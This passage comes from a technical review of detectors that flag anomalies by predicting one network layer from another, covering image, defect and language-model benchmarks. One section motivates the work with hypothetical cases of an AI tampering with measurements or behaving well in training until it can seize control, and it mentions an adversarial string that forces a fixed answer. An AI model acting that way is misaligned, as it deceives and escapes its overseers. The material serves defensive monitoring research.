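The best direct test of this scaling comes from *MaRS*, the single-layer autoencoder detector mentioned earlier. It does not map between two layers, so its results are relevant only to how to score a residual.

The detector takes features from the last layer of an image transformer whose weights stay fixed. An autoencoder with a two-layer encoder and a two-layer decoder compresses them to 128 numbers and rebuilds them, and training on ID images minimizes the squared error. The detector then estimates the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the ID residuals and gives each new image the score $r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r$. With $u_i$ as the principal directions of the residuals and $\lambda_i$ as the variances along them, this equals

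$$\sum_i \frac{(u_i^\top r)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

so an error counts for more in a direction where normal errors are small.

The tests cover three kinds of medical image. For microscope images, the reference set contains cells from stained tissue slides. The OOD images come from other scanners (covariate shift), other cancer types and species (near OOD), or unrelated medical tasks (far OOD). For chest X-rays, adults are ID and children are OOD. For close-up photographs of skin, lesions that arise from pigment cells are OOD and other lesions are ID, and there are only 1,535 training images. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over three runs, for MaRS, the plain length of the autoencoder's error, and, as a simpler baseline, the plain length of the error left by principal component analysis (PCA). Squaring a length does not change the ranking, so squared error would have the same AUROC.

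| Test | Autoencoder, plain length | MaRS | PCA, plain length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, other scanners | 0.865 | 0.934 | 0.921 |
| Cells, near OOD | 0.778 | 0.834 | 0.829 |
| Cells, far OOD | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.927 | 0.940 | 0.929 |
| Skin lesions | 0.509 | 0.592 | 0.573 |
| Average | 0.816 | 0.860 | 0.850 |

MaRS beats the plain autoencoder score on every test, by 0.044 on average. But PCA scored by the plain length of its error comes within about 0.01 of MaRS. Much of the improvement therefore only compensates for how poorly the plain score works with this autoencoder. A Mahalanobis distance computed directly on the features, without reconstruction, averages 0.853. On skin lesions, even the scaled score is not far above chance.

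An analysis of the residuals supports the proposed explanation. Fewer than a third of the principal directions account for over 90% of the normal residual variance. The ratio of OOD to ID squared error is 1.64 times as large in the remaining directions as in these high-variance ones. However, the analysis used one of the far-OOD sets, and the plain score already separates far-OOD images almost perfectly, so it does not establish that the same pattern explains the larger gains elsewhere.

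MaRS works best on features taken before the network's final normalization step, because normalization evens out the variances the score relies on. Anyone building a layer mapping should therefore compare residuals from before and after normalization.

### Pooling over tokens and patches

A text or image has many residuals, and the detector must pool them. If $s_1, \dots, s_T$ are the scores of the $T$ tokens and $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots$ are the same scores in descending order, the main options are

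$$\text{mean: } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} s_i \qquad \text{maximum: } s_{(1)} \qquad \text{top fraction: } \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)}$$

where $k$ is a small share of $T$, often 1%. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 995 score 1 and five score 20. The mean is about 1.1, hardly different from a normal text. The maximum is 20, and the mean of the top 1% is 10.5.

The maximum also has a weakness, because longer texts have more chances of a high score. If a normal token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold and tokens are independent, a text of 1,000 normal tokens has about a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, and a text of 10,000 has about a 63% chance. A detector that uses the maximum therefore needs a threshold that depends on text length.

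Qian and colleagues compared rules for pooling the same token scores on three collections of text. The average AUROC was 0.830 for the mean, 0.857 for the maximum and 0.871 for the highest few scores. The maximum was the best of the three on spam but the worst on grammatical errors. A learned combination of pooling rules reached 0.872, hardly better than the highest few scores alone, and it needed artificial anomalies for training.

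Pooling residuals across tokens before scoring them discards more information than pooling the scores. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two-token texts. Normal texts have one token vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while OOD texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to roughly (0, 0), so no score computed from the average can separate them. Residuals that point in opposite directions cancel in the same way. On a model that summarizes news, Hofmann and colleagues replaced the plain average with learned weights for each token and raised the average AUROC from 0.884 to 0.989. They used token vectors from one layer, and the new weights were part of a new detector, so the gain for a mapping residual could be quite different.

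A compromise is to average the scores in a short sliding window and take the highest average. This preserves the signal from a run of suspicious tokens while reducing the effect of a single noisy one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use windows of ten tokens in classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks from a language model's activations. Their classifiers are trained on labeled attacks, but long prompts dilute the signal in the same way.

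In images, the best way to combine patch scores depends on how much of the picture an anomaly covers. *AnomalyDINO* (2024) recommends a high percentile of the patch scores for large anomalies and a value close to the maximum for small ones. Detectors of manufacturing defects often average the top 1%, which in *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) means 14 of 1,369 patches. Some patches near the edge score high because of the network itself, whatever the picture contains, so one version of the detector in *One Subspace Is Not Enough* (2026) leaves out the two outermost rows and columns of patches.

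### Combining several layer pairs

Residuals from different layer pairs can differ greatly in scale. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, warn that in a plain sum the larger scores can overwhelm the smaller ones even if they are less informative. A standard solution is to replace each score by its rank among trusted inputs. If $n$ held-out trusted inputs have scores for layer pair $l$, a new input with score $s_l$ gets the conformal p-value

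$$p_l = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{held-out scores} \ge s_l\}}{n + 1}$$

A small value means that few trusted inputs score as high. The smallest possible value is $1/(n+1)$, so with 999 held-out inputs, a score just above all of theirs and a score a hundred times higher both get 0.001.

Fisher's method adds up $-\ln p_l$ over the layer pairs, while Bonferroni's uses the smallest $p_l$. If one input has p-values 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and another has 0.001, 0.6 and 0.6, their Fisher sums are about 9.0 and 7.9, so Fisher's method ranks the first input as more unusual. Bonferroni's method ranks the second as more unusual because its smallest p-value is lower. Fisher's method suits anomalies that affect many layer pairs slightly, and Bonferroni's suits those that affect one pair strongly.

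A sum of scores can also fail completely. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, consider two independent scores that follow a standard normal distribution on ID inputs. If an anomaly raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1, their sum has the same distribution as on ID inputs, so it cannot detect the anomaly. If the anomaly raises both, the sum works better than testing each score separately. The designer of a detector cannot tell which case will apply without knowing what anomalies will look like.

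Using more layers can also make the detector worse. In *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026), adding layers kept raising the AUROC for one medical image model but eventually lowered it for another. The detection scores there came from single layers, but uninformative layer pairs could also add noise to a combined residual score.

The standard cutoffs for Fisher's method assume independent p-values, but residuals from the same input are rarely independent. The simple fix is to treat the combined value as a new score and set its threshold on trusted inputs that were not used to fit the mapping or calibrate the p-values.

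### Setting the threshold

The builder chooses an acceptable false positive rate $\alpha$, computes the final score of each of $n$ held-out trusted inputs, and sorts the scores. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives the conformal rule, which sets the threshold at the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest score. With 999 inputs and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 950th. The detector flags any input that scores higher. For text, the held-out documents must go through the same pooling as new ones.

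If new normal inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones, the false positive rate is at most $\alpha$ on average over possible held-out sets. A builder has only one such set, and the true rate for that set may be higher. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) show in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that, for scores without ties, the true rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n + 1 - \ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. In the example this is Beta(50, 950), with mean 5% and standard deviation about 0.7 percentage points. With 100 held-out inputs and a target of 10%, the true rate has a real chance of exceeding 15%. Low targets need far more data, because the spread relative to the target is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$.

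The rule controls only false alarms. As Magesh and colleagues point out, nobody can guarantee a detection rate without knowing something about the anomalies. The guarantee on false alarms no longer holds if normal inputs in use differ from those in the trusted set.

### How many flags are real

The share of flagged inputs that are real anomalies is called precision. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs are anomalies, the detection rate is $d$ and the false positive rate is $f$, then

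$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

If one input in 1,000 is an anomaly, and a detector flags 95% of anomalies and 5% of normal inputs, then out of a million inputs it correctly flags 950 and wrongly flags 49,950. Only about 2% of the flagged inputs are anomalies.

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095% for half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate. Setting a threshold that gives a false positive rate within about 10% of that target takes roughly 105,000 held-out trusted inputs, by the formula for relative spread.

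Test sets with many anomalies hide this problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that flags failed runs by AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools), using a threshold set on trusted runs. On test data where 87% of runs had failed, precision was at least 0.97. At a false positive rate of 10%, the expected precision falls to 0.25 if 5% of runs fail and to 0.06 if 1% do. The paper recommends setting the threshold by how many alerts the staff can handle.

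The false positive rate depends on which normal inputs the test includes. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.117 when 2% of runs were attacks and all the others were plainly harmless. Its precision was only 0.039 when all the others were harmless runs that resembled attacks. A trusted set with only easy examples will therefore make a detector look more precise than it is.

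A second check that uses more compute can remove many false alarms. Kramár and colleagues use a full language model only for the roughly 8% of cases where their classifier is uncertain. They report fewer errors than with either alone, though with wide error bars. In the example above, a second check with the same error rates would raise the share of flags that are correct from 2% to about 27% if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Two scores computed from the same activations would probably share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

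## What these detectors achieve in image models

Three published systems apply layer mappings to images. Layer regression is designed to detect adversarial examples, and the other two are designed to detect defects in photographs of factory products. All three have high reported AUROCs, but to tell how much the mapping contributes, we need to compare them with the AUROCs of simpler scores on the same images.

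### Layer regression

Mumcu and Yilmaz call their detector "layer regression". Their 2024 preprint states as a theorem that an attack changes the last layer's output more than the first layer's, but the proof takes the growth between layers from earlier work. *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2025) calls the same claim a conjecture and adds the explicit assumption that the first layer's activations stay close to their clean values.

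The weaker wording is more accurate. The claim compares the largest change in any single activation at each layer, but the last layer outputs probabilities, which cannot change by more than 1, while first-layer activations have no such limit. The comparison therefore depends partly on the scale of each layer. In their experiment, Mumcu and Yilmaz avoid this by using a relative change,

$$\tilde d_i = \frac{\lVert a_i(x_{\text{adv}}) - a_i(x) \rVert}{\lVert a_i(x_{\text{adv}}) \rVert + \lVert a_i(x) \rVert}$$

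where $a_i(x)$ is the output of layer $i$ on the clean image and $a_i(x_{\text{adv}})$ its output on the attacked one. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, this relative change was larger at the feature vector than at the first layer.

The practical detector differs from the argument in several ways. The mapping is an MLP with two hidden layers, and it predicts the feature vector instead of the class probabilities. The score is the mean squared error instead of the largest single error. The source is a mixture of several layers, because a mapping from the first layer alone would have to approximate almost the whole network. A mapping from a layer close to the target would be easier to fit, but the attack would already have changed that layer's activations.

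The mapping takes its input from the 5th, 8th and 13th of a group of 15 convolutional layers in ResNet-50, and from the 8th, 13th and 17th of 23 attention outputs in ViT, an image transformer. It receives only a small part of each layer's output. For DeiT, another transformer, it receives the first 200 numbers from each of the first four tokens at three layers, or 2,400 numbers. Missing information therefore probably accounts for much of the error on clean images.

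The choice of source layers can matter a great deal. Mumcu and Yilmaz compared four choices for DeiT on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, under two standard attacks called PGD and PIF:

| Source layers | AUROC, PGD | AUROC, PIF |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 0.697 | 0.744 |
| 5th, 6th and 7th | 0.867 | 0.972 |
| 8th, 13th and 17th | 0.751 | 0.746 |
| Last attention layer | 0.567 | 0.521 |

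The main results repeat the figures for the 5th to 7th layers, so Mumcu and Yilmaz chose these layers using the same attacks on which they report performance. They did not use those attacks to set the mapping's weights. On ImageNet, the 8th, 13th and 17th layers of DeiT reach AUROCs of at least 0.985, so a good choice of layers for one data set may not suit another.

### Layer regression's results and baselines

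In the preprint, layer regression had an average AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.829 for the next best method. The preprint reports these as "average detection performance" of 97.6% and 82.9%, but they are not shares of attacks detected. Each average covers 84 results, one for each combination of seven attacks, six classifiers and two image collections. The preprint compares eight defenses, for a total of 672 results. Layer regression averaged 0.982 on ImageNet and 0.970 on CIFAR-100. Its lowest result was 0.846, for ViT on CIFAR-100 under an attack called ANDA.

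The next best method was VLAD, which compares the classifier's output with that of CLIP. None of the seven baselines uses a Mahalanobis distance, any other distance at a single layer, or drift. In the journal version, Mumcu and Yilmaz discuss a method that compares activations at several layers with those of known examples. They describe it as slow and not applicable to every network, but do not test it.

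Five of the seven baselines were designed to remove attacks by altering the image, for example with JPEG compression. Mumcu and Yilmaz turned them into detectors by flagging an image if the alteration changes the classifier's prediction. This gives only two possible scores, so the AUROC is the average of the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate. If such a detector flags 30% of attacked images and 10% of clean ones, its AUROC is 0.60. Most of these baselines therefore had little chance of competing with a detector that produces a continuous score.

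Another baseline, feature squeezing, also measures how the output changes when the image is simplified. Its AUROC was 0.005 for one classifier on CIFAR-100 under PIF. This means attacked images almost always scored lower than clean ones, so reversing the score would give 0.995. Since such a simple score could separate the two groups almost perfectly, layer regression's near-perfect result in that setting is weak evidence that the task needs a layer mapping.

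The test sets also leave out clean images that the classifier mislabels, though such mistakes happen in ordinary use. The sets include only clean images that it labels correctly and attacked images that it gets wrong. If mislabeled clean images also have large mapping residuals, the detector will raise more false alarms than these tests suggest.

Mumcu and Yilmaz later added EPS-AD, a detector that uses an image generator to examine how an image responds to many small changes. On 1,000 images and three classifiers, EPS-AD and layer regression both averaged 0.99, while VLAD averaged 0.88. Layer regression took 0.0004 seconds per image and EPS-AD took about 3 seconds. These times make layer regression about 7,500 times faster, although the paper gives a ratio of 1.3 million.

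Layer regression also works on video and speech. Its AUROC averaged about 0.93 on two video classifiers, slightly above VLAD's 0.91, and 0.99 on speech recognition under one attack. In one pair of speech clips, the attacked clip had fewer transcription errors than the clean one but more than ten times the mapping error, so at least in that pair, the score did not simply follow how hard the speech was to transcribe. A detector tested only on fixed attacks may still fail against an attacker who knows about it, and layer regression's AUROC falls to about 0.80 against such an attacker.

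### Forward and backward mappings

In *Learning to Be a Transformer to Pinpoint Anomalies*, Costanzino, Zama Ramirez and colleagues (2024) use layer mappings to find manufacturing defects. The trusted set contains only flawless examples of one product. They run a 12-block version of DINOv2 with fixed weights and fit two mappings between layers 8 and 12. The forward mapping predicts layer 12 from layer 8, and the backward mapping does the reverse. Each is a three-layer MLP with 768 units per layer that processes one patch at a time.

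In deeper layers, a patch's activations depend more on the rest of the image. The forward mapping must predict this context from local content, while the backward mapping must recover local content from the context. Costanzino and colleagues expect a small network to learn these relationships only for flawless products. They also assume that the model's computation between the two layers is reversible. Wang questions this assumption because the deepest blocks of DINOv2 lose local detail.

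Training minimizes the cosine error, which ignores vector length, but the final score uses the Euclidean length of the residual. Part of the score can therefore come from a length error unrelated to any defect. Costanzino and colleagues do not explain this choice, and the errors in direction and length are worth testing separately.

For each patch $i$, they multiply the lengths of the two residuals:

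$$\Delta_i = \lVert f_{8,i} - \hat f_{8,i} \rVert \cdot \lVert f_{12,i} - \hat f_{12,i} \rVert$$

Here $f$ is the actual activation vector at a layer and $\hat f$ is the prediction. The scale of each layer no longer affects the ranking, because doubling every error at one layer doubles every product. If both errors are normally about 1, a defect with errors of 10 and 1 scores 10, but a defect with errors of 10 and 0.1 scores 1 and looks normal.

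Costanzino and colleagues describe mapping in both directions as a fail-safe in case one mapping misses a defect. As the example shows, this works only if the mapping that misses the defect still produces about its normal error. To score the whole image, they enlarge the map of patch scores to the size of the original image, smooth it, and average the highest-scoring 0.1% of pixels.

### A comparison with distance from normal patches

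On MVTec AD, which covers 15 kinds of product, the method reached an image AUROC of 0.988, the best in the comparison. On VisA, which covers 12 kinds and contains many very small defects, it reached 0.964, behind PatchCore at 0.982 and EfficientAD at 0.968. PatchCore stores the feature vectors of normal patches and scores a new patch by its distance from the nearest stored ones. On VisA, this distance score, which uses no layer mapping, was better than the method at deciding whether an image contained a defect.

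The mappings were better at locating defects. Costanzino and colleagues measured this with AUPRO, which is higher when a detector covers more of each defective region with fewer false alarms on normal pixels. For the smallest quarter of defects in VisA, the mappings scored 0.935 and PatchCore 0.739, with false alarms allowed on up to 30% of normal pixels. The mappings used images of 1,036 × 1,036 pixels, while PatchCore could handle only 512 × 512 on the same hardware. But the mappings scored 0.809 even at 224 × 224, so resolution does not explain the whole difference.

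The underlying models also differ, since PatchCore normally uses a convolutional network. Costanzino and colleagues therefore ran PatchCore and a related method, SPADE, on DINOv2 features at the higher resolution. On VisA, both located defects less accurately than with their usual networks and much less accurately than the mappings. This comparison is more informative than the first because the mappings and the distance-based methods use the same model.

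It is good evidence that a mapping can add something to the nearest-neighbor distances these methods use, at least for locating defects. It does not cover image-level detection or the Mahalanobis distance. A distance method designed for DINOv2 might also do better than one adapted from another network. The comparisons with other detectors do not include a drift score, so they do not measure how well the raw change between layers would perform.

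Each large photograph provides 5,476 patches, so the mappings need few photographs. With five per product in VisA, AUPRO stayed above 0.9. Five photographs were enough for a useful detector on this benchmark, but they may not cover all normal variation, because patches from one photograph resemble one another. Anomalib has an open-source implementation called *L2BT*. Its example uses layers 7 and 11, which are presumably the eighth and twelfth layers, numbered from zero.

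### How FATE chooses its layers

Wang notes that Costanzino and colleagues chose their pair of layers from benchmark results. FATE's rule, which needs only normal images, starts with the average cosine similarity $\bar c(\ell)$ between the activations of block $\ell$ and those of the next block, taken over all positions in the training images. In the 24-block version of DINOv2, with blocks numbered from 0, the similarity is clearly lower at four boundaries:

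| Boundary | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Blocks 0 and 1 | 0.28–0.39 |
| Blocks 7 and 8 | 0.77–0.79 |
| Blocks 21 and 22 | 0.80–0.81 |
| Blocks 22 and 23 | 0.65–0.69 |
| All other neighboring blocks | 0.85–0.93 |

Wang calls these boundaries fault lines. Apart from the first boundary, which has its own version of the test, a boundary counts as a fault if it meets either of these conditions:

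$$\bar c(\ell) < \frac{\bar c(\ell-1) + \bar c(\ell+1)}{2} - 0.08 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \bar c(\ell-1) - \bar c(\ell) > 0.5\,\mathrm{std}(\bar c)$$

The first condition is met when a similarity is well below the average of its neighbors, and the second when the similarity drops suddenly. The boundary between blocks 21 and 22 meets only the second condition, because the next boundary has an even lower similarity, which pulls the average of the neighbors down too far for the first condition to apply.

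The faults divide the model into stretches of similar blocks. Wang uses two target layers: block 7, the last before a fault, and block 14, near the middle of the longest stretch. The source layers are blocks 1, 21, 22 and 23. Eight mappings connect each source to both targets. Wang acknowledges that the faults narrow the choice but don't determine every block, and that using block 1 is a convention. The same procedure selects blocks 3 and 7 as targets in two 12-block models.

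The similarity between neighboring blocks measures drift, which is how much activations change direction on normal images. Computing the same similarity between a source and a target layer would give a detector that doesn't require fitting a mapping. Wang does not report how such a detector performs.

### FATE's results

Wang reports that the detector with all eight mappings reaches an image AUROC of 0.9975 on MVTec AD, 0.9942 on VisA and 0.9427 on Real-IAD, a harder collection of 30 products photographed from five angles. Scores for individual Real-IAD products range from 0.860 for mints to 0.997 for zippers. Combining the five views of each object raises the Real-IAD average to 0.963.

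The main comparison is with Dinomaly, a family of detectors that reconstructs groups of layers from a compressed version. FATE's image AUROC is higher by 0.005 on VisA and 0.023 on Real-IAD, and lower by 0.001 on MVTec AD. Dinomaly locates defects more accurately on all three collections and is slightly better on Real-IAD when the five views are combined. Wang advises against reading much into differences below 0.01.

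FATE's published AUROCs are also higher than those of Costanzino and colleagues, by about 0.01 on MVTec AD and 0.03 on VisA. FATE uses a larger model, more mappings and a more elaborate score, so the difference does not show that Wang's layers are better.

A smaller test, on the three products in the BTAD image collection, illustrates how much a detector may depend on its trusted set. For one product, the official training set of supposedly normal images contains unidentified defects. FATE's AUROC was 0.888 for that product and at least 0.995 for the other two. The product may also be harder to inspect, which could explain part of the gap, but a builder should check the trusted images before changing the mapping.

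### How much comes from the mapping

FATE's image score depends on more than the mapping error. Wang multiplies each patch's error by a weight that is lower for the background, then subtracts either the median error or a blurred version of the error map, which gives two scores. A filter weakens gradual variation across the image, and each mapping's score is the average of the highest 0.2% of patches, about six out of 3,136. FATE averages both scores over the mappings, adjusts them to normal images, and takes the highest of these two and a third score for the product as a whole.

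The background weights come from a small classifier that estimates the probability $q$ that a patch belongs to the product. The patch keeps a share

$$w = f + (1-f)\,q$$

of its error, where $f$ is 0.1 or 0.7. A patch that certainly belongs to the background therefore keeps at least 10% of its error. This prevents the weighting from completely removing a defect that the classifier mistakes for background.

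Wang measured the effect of these weights on four products. A separate experiment compared a single mapping, from block 21 to block 14, with a network that reconstructs block 14's activations from a compressed version of them. Both networks had 1.58 million parameters and used the same training steps and scoring. The table gives the image AUROCs, with averages calculated from the individual results.

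| Product | Eight mappings, no background weights | Eight mappings, with weights | One mapping, 21 to 14 | Reconstruction of block 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | 0.9971 | 0.9985 | 0.9648 | 0.9565 |
| Screw | 0.9920 | 0.9920 | 0.9553 | 0.9076 |
| Circuit board | 0.9813 | 0.9918 | 0.9658 | 0.9602 |
| Macaroni | 0.9544 | 0.9915 | 0.9637 | 0.9806 |
| Average | 0.9812 | 0.9935 | 0.9624 | 0.9512 |

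The background weights add 0.012 on average, mostly from the macaroni images. They have no effect for screws, because an automatic check switches them off when the outline of the product looks unreliable. Without the weights, the eight mappings still reach 0.981, so the weighting is not the main source of the detector's performance.

The last two columns are FATE's closest test of whether predicting one layer from another helps. The mapping averages 0.011 higher than the reconstruction, but only because of screws. On the other three products, the mapping averages 0.965 and the reconstruction 0.966. Reconstruction uses only block 14's activations, so much of the signal may already be present in the target layer. Four products and one run are too few to settle this.

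Image detail can matter more than the choice of mapping. FATE uses overlapping patches, which give 3,136 positions per image. When Wang switched to DINOv2's normal patches, which give 1,024 positions, the average AUROC on six Real-IAD products fell from 0.935 to 0.902. The published ablations include no test of the filter or the pooling alone. Wang acknowledges that another experiment is needed to separate the mapping's contribution from that of the later processing.

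The layer-selection rule seems to contribute little beyond keeping the targets out of unsuitable blocks. On the four-product test, FATE's usual layers scored 0.990, evenly spaced sources 0.988, and eight random pairs 0.987. All the random targets lay between blocks 9 and 17, where defects still affect the activations. Dropping block 7 as a target lowers the score by only 0.004. Wang's text attributes a loss of 0.028 to replacing block 7, but the detailed table shows that this result comes from a detector with mappings only between blocks 7 and 14.

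Using several mappings has a clearer practical benefit. A single mapping from block 1 to block 14 reaches 0.998 on cables but only 0.928 on screws, where a mapping from block 21 to block 7 reaches 0.990. All eight mappings together come within 0.002 of the best single mapping on each of five products, so a builder who uses all eight does not need examples of defects to find the best one for each product.

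FATE's comparisons with distance from normal data are weaker than those of Costanzino and colleagues. Wang again uses cosine similarity to measure how far each patch's activations are from the average normal activations at the same position, but only to check which blocks respond to defects. Blocks 7 and 14 respond more strongly than the last three. Wang does not test this distance as a detector, though it could serve as one.

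The only published comparison with established distance methods uses Real-IAD at a lower resolution. FATE reaches 0.922, PatchCore 0.894 and PaDiM 0.803. PaDiM uses a separate Mahalanobis distance at each position, which makes it relevant to the question of source distance. However, Wang matched the image sizes only approximately and did not use the same underlying model for every method, so the gap cannot be attributed to the mappings.

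### Attacks, defects and OOD images

Adversarial examples, factory defects and OOD images differ in ways that affect a layer mapping. Layer regression relies on the attacker changing the image only slightly, so that the source activations stay nearly normal. A scratch on a cable need not change a classifier's output, and its patches may already be unusual at the source layer. An OOD image, such as a photograph of a butterfly among photographs of cats, ships and trucks, can be unusual at every layer.

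Each detector is also designed for its own task. Layer regression predicts one feature vector for the whole image, and a tiny scratch might hardly change that vector. FATE looks for a few patches with unusually large errors. If an attack raised the error evenly across an image, subtracting the median would remove much of the signal from FATE's patch scores, although the score for the whole product might still change.

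An AUROC on attacks or defects is therefore not evidence about OOD images. A mapping fitted to cables might produce a large error on a butterfly, but the butterfly's source distance would probably also be large, so a detector could flag it without a mapping. A more demanding test would use OOD images whose source activations resemble those of normal images and compare the mapping's error with both drift and source distance.

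## What has been found in language models

A proposal on an AI alignment forum is to divide a network into parts, train a simpler model to imitate each part on safe data (a process called distillation), and raise a warning when the real activations are too far from the imitation's predictions. The imitation is trained only on the inputs and outputs of the part it copies, so it has to learn its own way of computing the outputs. A variant predicts how strongly each word affects the output instead of predicting activations. The proposal is a few lines long and includes no experiments. Most published evidence is about simpler detectors that a layer mapping would have to outperform.

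### Outputs produced for unusual reasons

Such a warning would be useful for mechanistic anomaly detection, which Erik describes as flagging outputs that an AI produces for "unusual reasons". The builder has a trusted set of inputs but no labels marking other inputs as normal or anomalous.

Erik gives two examples of what the detector should catch. An AI might tamper with measurements to make a bad situation look good. Or it might behave well throughout training only because that serves its own aims, and then try to seize control once it can. In the second case, the AI would produce its output partly because it had concluded that the attempt can succeed, which was never a reason for its outputs during training.

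A layer mapping seems suited to this task because building one requires neither examples of anomalies nor an explanation of how the network works. If the unusual reason first affects the activations between the source and target layers, the mapping's input contains no information about it, so the mapping should predict badly. If the source activations already contain it, the residual depends on how well the mapping extrapolates.

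Many explanations can fit the same trusted data, and some would miss the anomaly. Erik therefore suggests searching for any explanation that fits the trusted data but not the new input, and flagging the input if one exists. A detector based on layer mappings could do something similar by fitting several kinds of mapping and flagging an input when any of them fails. This would also cause more false alarms, since each mapping makes its own mistakes.

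A comment on Erik's post proposes a test in which the model's outputs look ordinary. An attacker can search for a string of characters that makes a model answer "170" to any arithmetic question. The model then gives the same answer as it would to a sum that equals 170, but presumably calculates it differently. However, the string would look like gibberish, so a detector could flag the prompt from source distance alone.

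### Learning normal transitions between features

Shaheen and Mendelson ran the closest test of a learned mapping in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026). They wanted a specialized assistant to recognize requests outside its subject so it could reject them or pass them on. They used the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's language model Gemma-2.

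Their detector works with sparse autoencoders. These are wide autoencoders in which only a few units, called features, are active for any one token, and many features correspond to a recognizable topic or pattern. For each layer, Shaheen and Mendelson took an existing sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features and processed each text as follows:

1. Encode the activations of every token and average each feature over the tokens.
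2. Remove features that are active very often in text of all kinds.
3. Keep the ten strongest remaining features at each layer and ignore how strong they are.

The detector then learns which features at one layer usually accompany which features at the next. For each pair of neighboring layers, let $n_{ij}$ be the number of trusted texts with feature $i$ at the earlier layer and feature $j$ at the later one, and let $n_i$ be the sum of these counts over all $j$. The estimated probability of the transition is

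$$P(i \to j) = \frac{n_{ij} + \alpha}{n_i + \alpha D}$$

where $D$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ is a constant that keeps the probability of unseen pairs above zero. If a new text has the ten features $A$ at the earlier layer and the ten features $B$ at the later one, they form 100 combinations, and the score for this step is the average

$$a = \frac{1}{100} \sum_{i \in A,\; j \in B} \log \frac{1}{P(i \to j)}$$

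The final score is the average of $a$ over all the steps from one layer to the next.

Suppose feature $i$ occurs in 1,000 trusted texts. Each of them has ten features at the next layer, so $n_i$ is 10,000. If feature $j$ is among the ten in 800 of those texts, its probability is about 0.08 and the pair contributes about 2.5 to the average. If it is among them in only 10 texts, the probability is about 0.001 and the pair contributes about 6.9. (These figures ignore $\alpha$.)

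The table of probabilities is a learned relationship between layers, but it does not predict a vector, so it has no mapping residual. Shaheen and Mendelson also trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, to predict the features of the next layer, which is closer to a layer mapping. On four news topics, the recurrent network had an average AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.919 for the table and 0.912 for a third sequence model, so the more complex predictors did not improve on the table.

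### How well the transition detector works

The comparison method fine-tunes a second copy of the language model on the trusted texts. It scores a new text by its likelihood ratio, the ratio of the probabilities that the two copies assign to it. The table gives the AUROCs. For AG News, each figure is the average of four runs. Each run uses a different news topic as ID data and the other three topics as OOD data.

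| ID data | OOD data | Transitions, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups posts | SST-2, film review sentences | 0.978 | 0.987 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 20 Newsgroups posts | MNLI, sentence pairs | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 20 Newsgroups posts | RTE, sentence pairs | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 20 Newsgroups posts | IMDB, film reviews | 0.917 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
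| One AG News topic | Other AG News topics | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| ROSTD, assistant requests | Out-of-scope requests | 0.953 | 0.945 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| SNIPS, music, books and films | Weather and restaurants | 0.970 | 0.900 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| CLINC150, 150 kinds of request | Out-of-scope requests | 0.739 | 0.836 | 0.866 | 0.849 |

The transition detector clearly outperforms the other methods only on AG News. Its AUROCs on the newsgroup tests are high, but even an AUROC of 0.917 can come with many false alarms. With the smaller model, a threshold that catches 95% of the IMDB reviews also flags 62% of normal newsgroup posts, while the likelihood ratio flags less than 1%. The larger model improves detection on the newsgroup tests and CLINC150 but worsens it on the other three collections.

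Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the weak result on CLINC150 to features too coarse to tell 150 specific kinds of request apart. When they tried the method without sparse autoencoders, keeping only the 32 strongest raw activations at each layer, the average AUROC on AG News fell to 0.753. This is weak evidence against mappings between raw activations, because a linear mapping would use the size and sign of every activation, and this test discarded nearly all of that information.

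### Rare features and rare transitions

The score can be high without any unusual relationship between layers. Suppose the features at one layer tell us nothing about those at the next, and let $q_j$ be the share of trusted texts in which feature $j$ is active. With ten features per layer, the transition probability is then $q_j/10$ whatever the earlier feature is, and the score becomes

$$a = \log 10 - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in B} \log q_j$$

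which depends only on how rare the text's features are at the later layer. A feature that never occurred in the trusted texts also raises the score as a source feature. All its transitions get the probability $1/D$, so each pair contributes about 9.7.

Shaheen and Mendelson made two simpler detectors. One counts how many of a text's features have occurred at the same layer in the trusted set, and the other does the same for pairs of features from neighboring layers. Averaged over 12 combinations of in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, the AUROC was 0.845 for single features and 0.916 for pairs. Extending the pairs to three layers gave 0.913.

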